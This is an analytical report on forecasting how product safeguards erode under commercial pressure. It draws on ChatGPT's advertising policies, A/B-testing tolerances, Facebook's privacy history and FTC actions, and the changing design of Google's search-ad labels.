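# Predicting the gradual erosion of safeguards in AI assistants under commercial pressure

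## Safeguards, erosion and commercial pressure

A deployment safeguard is a rule, default setting, label or technical limit that protects users or third parties once a product is in use. AI assistants such as ChatGPT have many safeguards, as social networks, search engines and video sites did before them. Companies tend to introduce safeguards when a product is new, and sometimes loosen them once the product has to earn money. Erosion is a series of small changes that together leave a safeguard protecting less than it did at a stated starting date. Forecasting erosion means estimating which safeguards will weaken and by when.

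Technical writing on AI often uses the word "safeguards" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it mostly for layers in and around a model: safety training, input and output filters, and traffic monitors. According to the report, policymakers have little evidence on how well these safeguards work across real uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Both problems apply equally to ordinary product rules.

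Five kinds of safeguard cover most of the ground:

- A default is the setting a user has without choosing anything. A photo app might show a new album only to friends until its owner opens it to everyone.
- A label tells people what they are looking at, like the word "Sponsored" above a paid search result.
- A placement rule governs where something may appear, usually an advertisement. A broadcaster might refuse betting advertisements during children's cartoons.
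- A limit on recommendations restricts what a system suggests unasked. A video site might stop suggesting crash diets to teenagers, who could still search for them.
- A published commitment is a public promise about the company's own conduct, such as a note-taking app's pledge never to sell its customers' notes.

Outsiders can monitor some safeguards far more easily than others. Anyone can open a new account to check the default settings, or take a screenshot to record a label. A limit on recommendations is part of a ranking system, so researchers have to infer it from large samples of what the system recommends. Anyone can compare a written commitment word by word with last year's version, although practice may change even when the text does not.

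*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's rules on advertisements had changed four times since March. The number of changes alone does not establish whether users ended up with less protection.

Commercial pressure means incentives from revenue, growth, investors or rivals that make a weaker safeguard more profitable. For AI assistants it is now large. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising in ChatGPT reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 2026 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries. Such figures show that a company has a reason to loosen its rules, but they are not evidence that it has done so. Commercial incentives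 can also favour stronger safeguards when customers will pay for a product they trust.

### Changes that resemble erosion

Sometimes a company loosens a rule because the rule was bad, and on paper this correction can look exactly like erosion. Suppose an assistant refuses every question about medicine, including how much aspirin an adult may take. Narrowing the refusal shrinks the safeguard, but users lose no useful protection.

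The best available clue to whether a policy change reflects learning or drift is what prompted it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal after enough repetitions without disaster. They suggest that, across many policy revisions, learning should follow new safety information, while drift should follow competitive events. They call this a partial test and concede that the public record so far, including the revision histories of AI developers' safety policies, is consistent with either explanation. A single case will rarely settle the question, because a rival's launch and a new safety study can fall in the same month. A careful record therefore has to include both dates.

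Replacing a safeguard is different from removing it. A company may drop a warning banner and block the dangerous feature outright, in which case a count of warnings would show a loss even though users are safer. Replacement can also weaken protection, for example when a new control is offered only to adults with accounts but the old banner reached everybody. A fair comparison measures how well the old and new arrangements protect the same users from the same harm.

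Safeguards can also be weakened by a single open reversal, as when a company that promised to carry no advertisements announces that it will sell them. This may reduce protection more than years of small edits would, but everyone can see it, and users, journalists and regulators can respond. Because an open reversal is a single event, it needs its own base rate, meaning how often such reversals have happened in comparable past cases. It can also begin gradual erosion, because rules about advertisements only start to change once there are advertisements.

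### The starting date and the unit

Whether a safeguard has eroded can depend on the starting date used for comparison. If a hypothetical company launches with a strict privacy rule in 2020, drops most of it in 2022 and restores half of what it dropped in 2024, the safeguard is weaker than it was at launch but stronger than it was after the 2022 cut. Anyone measuring erosion therefore has to choose the starting date before seeing the history, because otherwise they can pick the date that gives the answer they want. The natural choices are the product's launch or the day the company made the promise.

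People can lose sight of how things started even when no one hides it. The biologist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for each generation's tendency to take the conditions it first met as normal. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes an example from Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older fishermen who work with beach nets, 73% recognised one species of shark as overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. Similarly, someone who first used an AI assistant last month never saw the rules it launched with, and may assume the current ones have always applied.

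In a forecast of erosion, the unit of measurement matters as much as the date. Analysts might count edits to a policy, the share of users whom a default protects, or the share who can tell an advertisement from an answer. Nine out of ten edits may only reword a policy, while the tenth opens a large gap in its protections. A change of default that applies only to new accounts affects no existing users on the day it takes effect, but after enough turnover it applies to nearly all users. When counting edits, it makes sense to count only material changes, which alter what a safeguard covers, when it applies, whom it binds, how strongly it binds or what follows from it. Some material changes are also silent, meaning that the company doesn't identify them in its own account of the revision.

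### How small steps add up

Software companies usually test a change by showing the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, which is called an A/B test. Suppose a company accepts any change that lowers the number of users who recognise an advertisement by no more than 1% relative to the previous version. If each change lowers recognition by the full 1%, the share of the original level left after *n* changes is 0.99^*n*. After twenty changes, about 82% is left, so if 60 in every 100 users recognised the advertisements at the start, about 49 still do. After 69 changes, recognition has fallen by half. Every change would pass its test, because each test compares the new version only with the one before it. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual product.

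An allowance of that size is plausible, though. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, examines "neutral launches", which are changes, such as moving to a new codebase, that are supposed to leave the product's main measures where they were. According to the paper, most testing platforms approve such a change if the confidence interval around its measured effect includes zero. That rule treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is none. It is also more lenient with small, noisy tests, because they give wider intervals. With a standard error of 1%, a change could show a measured fall of almost 2% and still pass at the usual 95% level. Twenty real falls of that size would leave a measure at about 67% of its original level.

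Their replacement is to estimate the expected loss from launching. For a measured effect *m* with standard error *s*, it is

*s* φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The figure rises both when harm is likelier and when the harm would be worse, so a noisy test becomes harder to pass. With the same standard error of 1%, a limit of 1% on expected loss would stop a change once the measured fall reached about 0.9%. That limit reproduced the decisions of an expert committee on 17 past experiments, of which the committee had launched 14 and blocked 3.

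Seventeen experiments is a small sample, and none of this concerns advertising labels in particular. The rule is stricter than the one it would replace when the data are noisy, but it can be more lenient when they are plentiful. With a standard error of 0.1%, for example, a measured fall of 0.5% would fail the old rule but pass a 1% limit on expected loss. The rule also judges one launch at a time, so the losses from a long run of launches just under the limit would add up. Alcain and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning of "cumulative metric erosion" because teams that keep trying variants until one passes will sometimes pass by luck.

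Someone has to choose how much harm a product change may do, and under pressure they may choose a generous margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) discusses guardrail metrics, which a change must not harm by more than a preset margin. It proposes running two tests on each metric, one for whether the loss stays within the margin and one for whether there is any loss. If a large experiment finds a loss that is within the margin, the product has become measurably worse even though the rules allowed the change, and the margin was probably too wide.

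Medicine has studied the same problem for longer. Drug trials often aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than the current one. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, the losses can accumulate, which researchers call biocreep. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated each of 174 such trials 10,000 times to see how often a treatment that passed was actually worse than the old one, and found a median of 56% across the trials.

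That number depends heavily on the assumption that 69% of the new treatments going into the tests were worse. When Gladstone and Vach assumed instead that half were worse, the average fell to 36%. The tests do filter out bad candidates, but how many remain depends heavily on how many there were to begin with.

The same holds for the twenty product changes. The 82% figure holds only if every change moves recognition in the same direction. If ten of the changes lowered recognition by 1% and the other ten raised it by 1%, it would end at 99.9% of where it began. Small tolerances are harmless when changes are as likely to help as to hurt, but they become dangerous when something pushes steadily one way, as it would if fainter labels brought in more clicks.

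*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine drugs, recommends a repair that is fairly simple, which is to base each new margin at least partly on the old trials against placebo and not only on the latest drug. A company could similarly keep a small group of users on the launch version of a label, or repeat its first recognition survey every year and compare the result with the first year's.

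### Rasmussen's model of drift

To account for where a steady push comes from, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures the way people work in an organisation as a point moving inside a space. The space has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, past which an accident may happen.

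People constantly vary how they work, which Rasmussen likens to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Management rewards variations that save money and staff prefer those that save effort, so the variations that stick mostly move away from the economic and workload boundaries. The "very likely" result, in his words, is a systematic migration towards the limit of acceptable performance, which can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe. In his analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, the people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and harbour design were each trying to run their own part economically, and none of them could see the whole system.

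Several layers of protection make the drift harder to notice, because when one layer fails, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Under cost pressure, the layers therefore tend to decay together. In an AI assistant, for example, one team might make the advertising label fainter because a placement rule keeps advertisements away from sensitive conversations, while another team relaxes the placement rule because the label is there.

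Rasmussen was sceptical of the usual remedies. A safety campaign counters the drift only while someone keeps it going, and people adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up. He had more hope for making the boundary visible to the people working near it.

The model has serious gaps as a forecasting tool. It gives the direction of movement but not the speed, so it can't predict dates. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, adds that it is hard to turn into measurements for software, where many of the useful signals are shares of a whole whose parts keep changing. When fewer people notice a label, there is also no wreck to investigate, as there is when a ferry capsizes. The label's "boundary" may be only a legal requirement or the point at which users get angry.

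The selection of cases is probably the worst problem. Rasmussen argued largely from accidents, but organisations that never drifted, or drifted and recovered, do not produce accident reports. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own study of three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them so fully. They say the cases establish how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure". A forecaster needs that frequency, and can only estimate it by collecting cases where safeguards held or grew stronger as well as cases where they weakened.

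### What to record and what to predict

Although a social network's privacy settings and an AI developer's safety policy seem to have little in common, changes to them can be compared if the same seven facts are recorded for each change. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the change took effect, and when the company announced it if that differs | 3 March 2025 |
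| Safeguard before and after | The exact wording or setting on each side of the change | "Sponsored" in a shaded box; afterwards the same word without shading |
| Direction | Weaker, stronger, mixed or unclear, against both the previous version and the starting date | Weaker on both |
| How it was announced | A public statement, an edited help page, a discovery by outsiders, or nothing | Edited help page |
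| Pressure present | Revenue targets, rivals' launches or investors' demands, and any new safety information | A rival had begun selling advertisements two weeks earlier; no new safety finding |
| Public reaction | Complaints, press coverage, action by regulators, users leaving | One article in the trade press |
| Later reversal | What the company restored and when, or "none" with the date of the last check | Shading restored in November 2025 |

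The "direction" row records a plain verdict, and people may take a slow change more seriously when they see it in a simple form. In experiments with 799 people, summarised in the NOMIS Foundation's *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025), participants judged the impact of warming to be greater when they saw yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake had frozen each winter, than when they saw average temperatures. The effect was moderate (0.40 standard deviations). Climate charts are very different from advertising policies, so the finding may not carry over. A yes-or-no entry also loses detail, so it is worth keeping the exact wording on the sheet too.

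Past cases supply base rates and help forecasters look for leading indicators, which are observable changes that tend to occur before a safeguard is weakened. A job posting for an ad salesperson might be one, if past companies posted such jobs before they changed their rules and companies that kept their rules did not.

A forecaster has to produce a dated, checkable claim with a probability. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, warned that later versions of ChatGPT's advertising might not follow the principles of the first, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Her warning may prove right, but it has no deadline or agreed test, so nobody could mark it wrong. A forecast on the same subject would read more like this: "On 31 December 2027, the assistant's published advertising policy will permit advertisements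 in conversations about mental health: 30%."

The wording specifies the safeguard, the date and the document used to decide the outcome, so two people who disagree about the company's motives should still agree on the result. It should also cover awkward outcomes, such as the company withdrawing the policy altogether. The 70% not assigned to weakening should be split too, perhaps into 60% for no material change and 10% for a stricter rule, because a forecaster who asks only about weakening can't record that a safeguard improved.

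## Facebook's privacy defaults

When Facebook opened in 2004, only people with a university email address could join, and by default only friends and fellow students could see a user's profile. *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) reports that users could not at first show their profiles to everyone. By the end of 2009, Facebook made some information public and offered no setting to hide it.

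The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Facebook's Eroding Privacy Policy* (2010) quotes six versions of the policy from those years. The foundation campaigns for digital rights and chose the passages to show a decline, but the quoted wording is Facebook's.

| Policy text | What people who were not friends could see by default | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | The profile, if they were at the same university | Visible only to "groups specified by you" |
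| 2006 | The profile, if they shared the user's school or local area | Defaults limit profiles to "your school, your specified local area" |
| 2007 | The profile, if they shared a network; for all other Facebook users, name, school and a small photo in search results | Visible to "the networks you allow" |
| November 2009 | Certain types of information, open to the whole internet | "may be accessed by everyone on the Internet" |
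| December 2009 | Also name, photo, friend list, gender, region, networks and the Pages a user followed | These "do not have privacy settings" |
| April 2010 | The same, with apps and websites that a user connected to also receiving friends' names and photos | Settings "only control who can see the connection on your profile page" |

On the wording alone, each version protects less than the one before it. EFF quotes nothing for 2008.

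The policy texts are an imperfect guide to practice. Between 2006 and 2009, a "network" could be far larger than a campus. Privacy International's *Facebook's eroding privacy policies* notes that regional networks sometimes led people to share their profiles with entire cities or even countries. The November 2009 text may look worse than it was, because some of its bluntness may be better disclosure of defaults that already existed. Facebook drafted it under a settlement with Canadian regulators to make its policy clearer (Corbin, 2009, *Facebook Rejiggers Privacy Rules Following Probe*).

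Matt McKeon, a developer at IBM Research, turned the same history into a chart of how many people could see each type of personal data by default. In *The Evolution of Privacy on Facebook*, he explains that he worked out the settings from memory and his own reading of Facebook's terms. The audience sizes came from Google, Facebook's data team and "wild guesses". He used a logarithmic scale so that audiences of 100 and a billion would both fit.

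One of McKeon's estimates doesn't follow from its assumptions. If users have 130 friends each and two-thirds of their friends' friends overlap, each user has about 5,600 friends of friends, not the 8,450 he gives. He also dates the "friends of friends" audience to 2008, although the 2007 policy already mentions it. He thinks this option made the audience smaller for people in very large networks, which would have increased their privacy. The chart is useful for the general direction, but its numbers aren't reliable enough to use in a forecast.

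### The change of December 2009

On 9 December 2009 Facebook introduced new privacy settings, which it presented as simpler tools that gave users more control. Privacy International credits the redesign with giving users finer control over who could see each post and with abolishing the regional networks. But it also made friend lists public, including those of users who had restricted them. The record sheet therefore lists the direction as mixed for posts and weaker for friend lists.

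The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that Facebook made the change without warning users or asking for their approval. If so, Facebook gave users little notice, although the new policy listed the affected categories.

By the next day Facebook had let users remove the friend list from their profile page, according to an update reproduced by Sequence Inc., but the list remained publicly available and apps could still read it. A week later ten privacy groups complained to the FTC. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Statement in Response to FTC Complaint Filed Regarding Facebook Privacy Settings* (2009) was milder and said that many users seemed to know about the new controls and were adjusting them.

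### The Carnegie Mellon profiles

In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) measured what strangers could see on 5,076 Facebook profiles, mostly of undergraduates, that were in Carnegie Mellon University's network in 2005. They took seven snapshots of the profiles up to May 2011, using an account that belonged to the network but had no friends. For each of twelve fields, they recorded the share of profiles that showed this account any content, so "visible" means visible to a stranger at the same university.

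| Field | November 2005 | October 2009 | November 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite music | 66.9% | 13.5% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Hometown | 78.5% | 13.6% | 33.3% | 40.8% |
| High school | 86.0% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Favourite films | 65.6% | 13.1% | 25.7% | 26.4% |
| Birth date | 86.2% | 22.4% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Political views | 60.4% | 13.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |

All twelve fields became less visible between 2005 and 2009. More than 98% of the users stayed in the network, so graduates leaving it can't explain the fall. Facebook was loosening its policy in the same years, which suggests that these users were hiding or deleting information faster than the company was exposing it. The data can't distinguish hiding from deleting.

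The trend then split between October 2009 and November 2010, when the share of profiles showing favourite music nearly tripled while the shares showing birth dates and political views kept falling. Stutzman and colleagues trace the difference to a second change, on 19 April 2010, when Facebook offered to turn the text in some fields into links to Pages, its public profiles for things such as bands, schools and towns. The screen had buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later" but none for refusing. The December policy had already made Page connections public, so users who accepted the links made previously private text public.

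The contrast between fields is strong evidence that the interface mattered. If the students had just become more relaxed about privacy, they would presumably have shown more birth dates too. But the increases match the converted fields a little less closely than the paper claims. Disclosure of home addresses rose from 7.7% to 10.4%, but Facebook's list of converted fields included current city, not street address. Disclosure of "Looking for", a field about the kind of relationship a user wanted, rose almost as much, and that field wasn't on the list either.

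The study can't separate the effects of the December and April changes, because both happened between the same two snapshots and affected every group of users. The twelve fields also exclude friend lists, the most disputed part of the December change. The researchers always viewed profiles from inside the university network, so a hometown that went from visible on campus to visible worldwide would count as unchanged. Early users at one university are also a poor sample of Facebook's later membership.

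A further finding is that while users showed less to strangers, they probably shared more with friends, and so with audiences they couldn't see, namely Facebook itself, apps and, indirectly, advertisers. The evidence for this is mostly qualitative, but it includes the growth of the profile, which had more than three times as many fields in 2012 as in 2005.

### Changes towards more privacy

On 26 May 2010 Facebook responded to criticism with simpler controls. Users could choose the audience for everything they posted with one setting, and could again hide their friend lists and the Pages they followed. This reversed much of the December change within six months, at least for people who used the new options. Yet restoring these options did not return profiles to their earlier state. In the Carnegie Mellon snapshot of November 2010, music, hometowns and schools were still far more visible than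 in October 2009. Their visibility had not fallen by the following May, apart from a tiny dip for music.

In May 2014 Facebook changed the default audience for new users' first posts to friends only. For most people it had been public. Existing users kept their settings. This one default became stricter than it had been at launch, when a profile was visible to a whole university by default, though the comparison is loose because status updates did not exist then.

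### Votes on policy changes

Facebook had also made promises about how it would change its rules. In February 2009, according to Medzini's *Prometheus Bound*, it revised its terms to claim broad, permanent rights over users' information, then withdrew the revision on the eve of a formal complaint. Later that month, Facebook (2009) announced that it would let users comment and vote on its governing documents. A result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users voted. Later proposals would go to a vote only if they drew enough comments, a threshold Facebook set at 7,000. The process did not cover decisions about launching products.

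Three of twelve proposals over the next three years reached a vote, according to *A Democracy called Facebook* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos. The November 2009 privacy policy, with its "everyone" defaults, did not reach a vote because it drew too few comments, according to Internet News' *Facebook Adopts Simplified Privacy Policy*. Users did not vote on the December change either.

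In April 2009, 74.3% of voters approved the new system. In June 2012, 86.9% rejected changes to the data policy, after critics had organised tens of thousands of comments to force the vote. Turnout never passed 0.4%, so Facebook adopted the rejected changes.

The last vote, in December 2012, was on a proposal to end voting. Schrage (2012) reported for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 668,872 people voted and 589,141 of them wanted to keep the existing policies. That was 88% of the votes but well under 0.1% of users, and Facebook adopted the proposal. Schrage wrote that the company had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the vote and found many complaints about how Facebook had notified users, including from people who had found the email in a spam folder after voting closed.

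The vote was a much weaker safeguard than it sounded, and it weakened further as Facebook grew, even though the rule stayed the same. The required turnout, 30 per cent of active users, rose from about 60 million votes in 2009 to more than 300 million by the end of 2012. The first vote drew about a hundredth of the required turnout. Facebook said then that it would consider a lower threshold but never introduced one. As early as April 2009, a forecaster could have concluded that users were very unlikely ever to block a change this way.

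Users' comments may have had more effect than their votes. Facebook (2012) said it had received more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and had made dozens of substantive changes in response, though this is the company's own assessment.

### The 2011 order and the 2019 penalty

The FTC acted on the privacy groups' December 2009 complaint almost two years later, in November 2011, when it announced eight charges and a proposed settlement. Besides challenging the December change, the agency alleged that apps could reach nearly all of a user's personal data, and that choosing "Friends Only" did not keep information from the apps those friends used. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law.

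The order became final in the summer of 2012. It required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information in a way that "materially exceeds" (quoted in Hunton Privacy Blog, *Facebook Settles FTC Charges*, 2011) their privacy settings. Outside assessors also had to review the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

To repeat the December 2009 change under the order, Facebook would have needed consent from the people whose choices it was overriding, and each violation could have cost up to $16,000. That was a real deterrent for a company with a billion users, but it is hard to know what the order prevented because there is no record of the plans it may have discouraged.

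The order did not stop the problem with apps. In 2019 the Department of Justice alleged that developers had kept collecting data about users' friends, and that this was "the very same conduct" as in the first count of the original complaint. Some of these arrangements lasted until June 2018, by which time three of the outside assessments had fallen due. One developer had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued that the developer and the consultancy had deceived Facebook and that the company had not violated the order, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*.

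The FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019, seven years after the order took effect. The penalty was very large, but it was less than an eighth of Facebook's 2017 revenue.

The consent rule also protected only choices that users had already made. It did not determine what a new account should show by default or limit how much data Facebook could collect for its own use. Facebook changed both the default and its data collection in 2014, in opposite directions.

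### Srinivasan's market-power explanation

Srinivasan, who worked in digital advertising, argues that Facebook's privacy got worse because competition faded. Facebook charged users nothing, so it had to compete on quality, and it drew users from MySpace, the early leader, partly by offering more privacy. While users had alternatives, Facebook backed down when it reduced privacy too much. Once its rivals were gone, it could make the product worse for users, much as another monopolist might raise prices.

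Her main evidence is Facebook's tracking of people on other companies' websites. Facebook's 2004 privacy policy promised not to use cookies, small files that can identify a browser, to collect private information. In November 2007 the company launched Beacon, which reported what users did on partner sites and published it to their friends. A researcher showed that Beacon sent the data even when people clicked "No, Thanks". After petitions and lawsuits, Facebook apologised, let users opt out and eventually closed the service.

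The 2010 "Like" button put Facebook's code on far more sites. When researchers found that the code could identify visitors, Facebook said it did not use the data to target advertisements, but in June 2014 it announced that it would.

The dates fit fairly well for tracking, but they don't prove the cause, because by 2014 Facebook also had public shareholders and more than a billion users. Srinivasan treats the closure of Orkut, Google's early social network, as the final exit of a rival, but the news report she cites is dated 30 June 2014, eighteen days after Facebook's announcement. Google's newer network, Google+, was also still running.

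The dates of Facebook's changes to profile visibility fit Srinivasan's argument badly. Facebook made the most serious changes in December 2009 and April 2010, when by her account competition still restrained it, and gave new users a more private default in May 2014, when she considers its monopoly complete. Because she confines her case to tracking, these dates limit how far her argument extends but don't refute it. Facebook's move to simpler controls in May 2010 fits her argument better, since MySpace was then advertising stronger privacy to attract users. But four US senators had written to Zuckerberg the month before, and political pressure could explain the retreat equally well.

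Competition may even have pushed Facebook to make profiles more public. Stutzman and colleagues mention that Twitter, where most posts were public, was threatening older networks at the time and contributing to new norms of privacy. If so, a rival can weaken or protect a safeguard, depending on what the rival offers.

It probably also matters who can see the data. Users notice when strangers can read their profiles, and they complain. Tracking by the company is harder to notice and more directly useful for selling advertisements. That would explain why, within a month in 2014, Facebook restricted what strangers could see and expanded its own tracking, though one company's history is weak evidence for a general rule. If this explanation is right, tracking is the closer precedent for AI assistants, because other users rarely see a person's conversations with an assistant, and Meta, Facebook's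 parent company, already uses such conversations to target advertising.

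## Labels on search advertisements

Since 2002 Google has marked its text advertisements in at least ten different ways. Old screenshots preserve most of the designs, so their history is easier to reconstruct than that of Facebook's early defaults. Much less evidence exists on how many users recognised the advertisements, and many judgments about whether a label got weaker are based only on how it looks.

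The FTC first gave search companies guidance on labelling advertisements in 2002, when Google was using the words "Sponsored links". The advocacy group Commercial Alert had complained that seven companies, not including Google, were failing to disclose advertisements among their results. In *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies for Paid Placement* (2002), the FTC's staff recommended no formal action. They asked all search companies to distinguish paid rankings with "clear and conspicuous disclosures", but did not prescribe a colour, size or wording. They also asked companies to explain any scheme in which websites paid to be included, and to say nothing misleading about how they chose results.

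The seven companies ran 12 search sites, and 11 of these already kept paid rankings apart from the other results, though some labelled them with vague terms such as "Spotlight" or not at all. AltaVista, Terra Lycos and AOL responded that their disclosures were adequate, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes*. The FTC later wrote that search engines had "embraced" the guidance before their compliance declined. If so, a letter with no penalty worked for some years. Google kept the label "Sponsored links" until November 2010.

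### From a shaded box to a larger heading

Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* gives most of the dates in the table below. The colour measurements come from *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* (Edelman, 2014). Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, took the red, green and blue values of each background from screenshots and calculated how far the colour was from black, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. He discloses that he consults for companies that compete with Google, and says no client requested, approved or paid for his writing on the subject.

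| Date | Change | Direction from the previous design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No more shading behind advertisements at the side of the page | Weaker | Screenshots |
| 2007 | Box above the results goes from blue to yellow; only the top line of each advertisement is clickable | Unclear for the colour, stronger against accidental clicks | Both colours score 0.935; Google described the clickable area |
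| 2010 | Violet box replaces yellow | Unclear | Both score 0.947 |
| November 2010 | "Ads" replaces "Sponsored links" | Unclear | Clearer word, but 74% less label area |
| 2011 | Yellow returns | Weaker | Score rises to 0.971, closer to white |
| 2013 | Paler yellow | Probably weaker | Visual comparison by Search Engine Land |
| 2013–14 | Small yellow "Ad" tag beside each advertisement replaces the box | Weaker | Far less colour; a jump in paid clicks at one company |
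| 2016 | Green tag | Probably weaker | Same green as the web addresses in all results |
| 2017 | Green letters in a thin green outline | Probably weaker | Less solid colour |
| 2019–20 | Black "Ad" with no outline, on phones and then on desktop | Weaker | Closer match to unpaid results; public complaints |
| 2022 | Bold black "Sponsored" on its own line | Probably stronger | More prominent, but a vaguer word |
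| 2025 | Larger "Sponsored results" heading that stays in view, with a button to hide the advertisements | Stronger | Google's description of the design |

The box above the results did not lighten steadily. It was a little darker in 2004 (0.934) than in 2002 (0.943 to 0.952), and it darkened slightly again between 2011 and 2012. Edelman's scores also don't quite match reports of a paler yellow in 2013, since he records 0.960 for both 2012 and 2013 and 0.966 in early 2014. He says he probably missed some colours, and Google often tested several at once. The scale also measures lightness and ignores hue, so a pale yellow and a pale grey can have the same score even if one stands out more on a white page.

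From the end of 2013 to 2020, though, every major redesign made advertisements look more like the results around them. The yellow tag shrank from 40 pixels wide in early tests to 22 by the summer of 2014. The tag did improve on the box in one way, by labelling each advertisement separately.

Google gave reasons for its changes other than attracting more clicks. In 2007 it said that the new clickable area would reduce unintended clicks, which presumably cost it some revenue. Sundeep Jain, who oversaw Google's text advertisements, said the green tag of 2016 was meant to reduce the number of colours on a small screen. Google may well have been sincere, but using fewer colours also leaves fewer ways to distinguish advertisements from the rest of the page.

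### What users recognise

Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) ran the most direct test of wording in *Advertising Disclosures*. They recruited people through an online survey company and asked them to find three websites selling an inflatable mattress, then three treatments for leukaemia. Participants searched through a browser window that the researchers controlled. Without telling them, the researchers randomly assigned each person to see advertisements labelled "Sponsored links", "Ads" or "Paid Advertisements" on working search pages. They took "Paid Advertisements" from earlier FTC cases about advertising in other media.

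Edelman and Gilchrist's main analysis included 449 of the 723 people who finished. They estimate that the label "Paid Advertisements" reduced clicks on advertisements by 25% compared with "Sponsored links" and 27% compared with "Ads". The effect appeared mainly in the mattress task and was not statistically significant in the leukaemia task, where people clicked on few advertisements under any label.

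These estimates are adjusted for age, education, income, time online, online shopping and gender. The paper's unadjusted averages, added up over both tasks, give a fall of about 18% compared with "Sponsored links" and only 4% compared with "Ads". Random assignment should make the groups similar, so an estimate that grows this much after adjustment is fragile.

Edelman and Gilchrist excluded people who clicked on more than 16 links. That removed 13 people who saw "Paid Advertisements" and 11 who saw "Ads", but only 3 who saw "Sponsored links". People who click on many links probably click on more advertisements too, so removing more of them from the "Paid Advertisements" group could produce part of the fall.

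Answers to the follow-up questions suggest that the clearer label informed people rather than just scaring them off. Among the 233 people with usable answers, those who saw "Paid Advertisements" reported more accurately how many advertisements they had clicked. The label also seemed to help the least experienced people most. Participants without a college degree clicked on 31% fewer advertisements when they saw it, about the same number as graduates.

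The change Google made in 2010, from "Sponsored links" to "Ads", had no detectable effect in the experiment. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that the click rate on advertisements for clients of The Search Agency, a marketing firm, rose by 11.4% after the change. The firm had no randomised comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise. But if "Ads" had made advertisements much easier to recognise, and people avoid the ones they recognise, clicks should have fallen. In *A Closer Look at Google's Advertisement Labels*, Edelman still judges "Ads" a net improvement, mainly because "Sponsored links" was so unclear. For example, one user interviewed in 2003 said that "sponsored sounds like charity".

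People seem to prefer unpaid results when they can tell them from ads. In *An Examination of Searcher's Perceptions of Sponsored Links*, participants looked at the unpaid results first more than 82% of the time. A label that fewer people notice should therefore bring ads more clicks.

Surveys can't show whether recognition of search advertisements rose or fell over the years, because each asked a different group a different question. A 2005 survey by the Pew research group found that 38% of searchers knew of any distinction between paid and unpaid results, and that fewer than half of those could always tell them apart. A survey that the FTC cited in 2013 found that people failed to recognise advertisements about half the time. In 2014 the consultancy Bunnyfoot reported that 36% of people did not recognise Google's advertisements.

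### The 2013 letter and the end of shading

In June 2013 the FTC's staff wrote to search companies again, with more specific advice. They recommended prominent shading with a clear outline, a prominent border, or both. They also wanted a text label in plain language, large enough to notice and placed above or to the left of the advertisements. They warned that some background shading had become too faint to see on many screens.

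According to the FTC, the letters went to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to 17 specialised ones. The agency wanted paid results to be clearly distinguishable whatever form search took in future, and mentioned voice assistants. Its reasoning therefore extends to advertisements in ChatGPT.

Months later Google began to remove its shading altogether. Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* reported that Google had no border between text advertisements and other results on desktop. Bing used a light grey "Ad" label and a faint line below the top block of advertisements. Yahoo had a similar line but did not label each advertisement. Bing and Google separated advertisements more clearly on phones, where Bing still shaded them light green and Google put them on separate cards.

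Edelman learned from a journalist at *The Guardian* that Google read the letter as allowing either visual cues or text labels. That reading has some support, because the letter permitted any method that was "noticeable and understandable to consumers". Edelman objects that the letter recommended a text label "in addition to" visual cues, and the wording of the recommendations better supports his reading. But a company could depart from the recommendations without automatically breaking the law.

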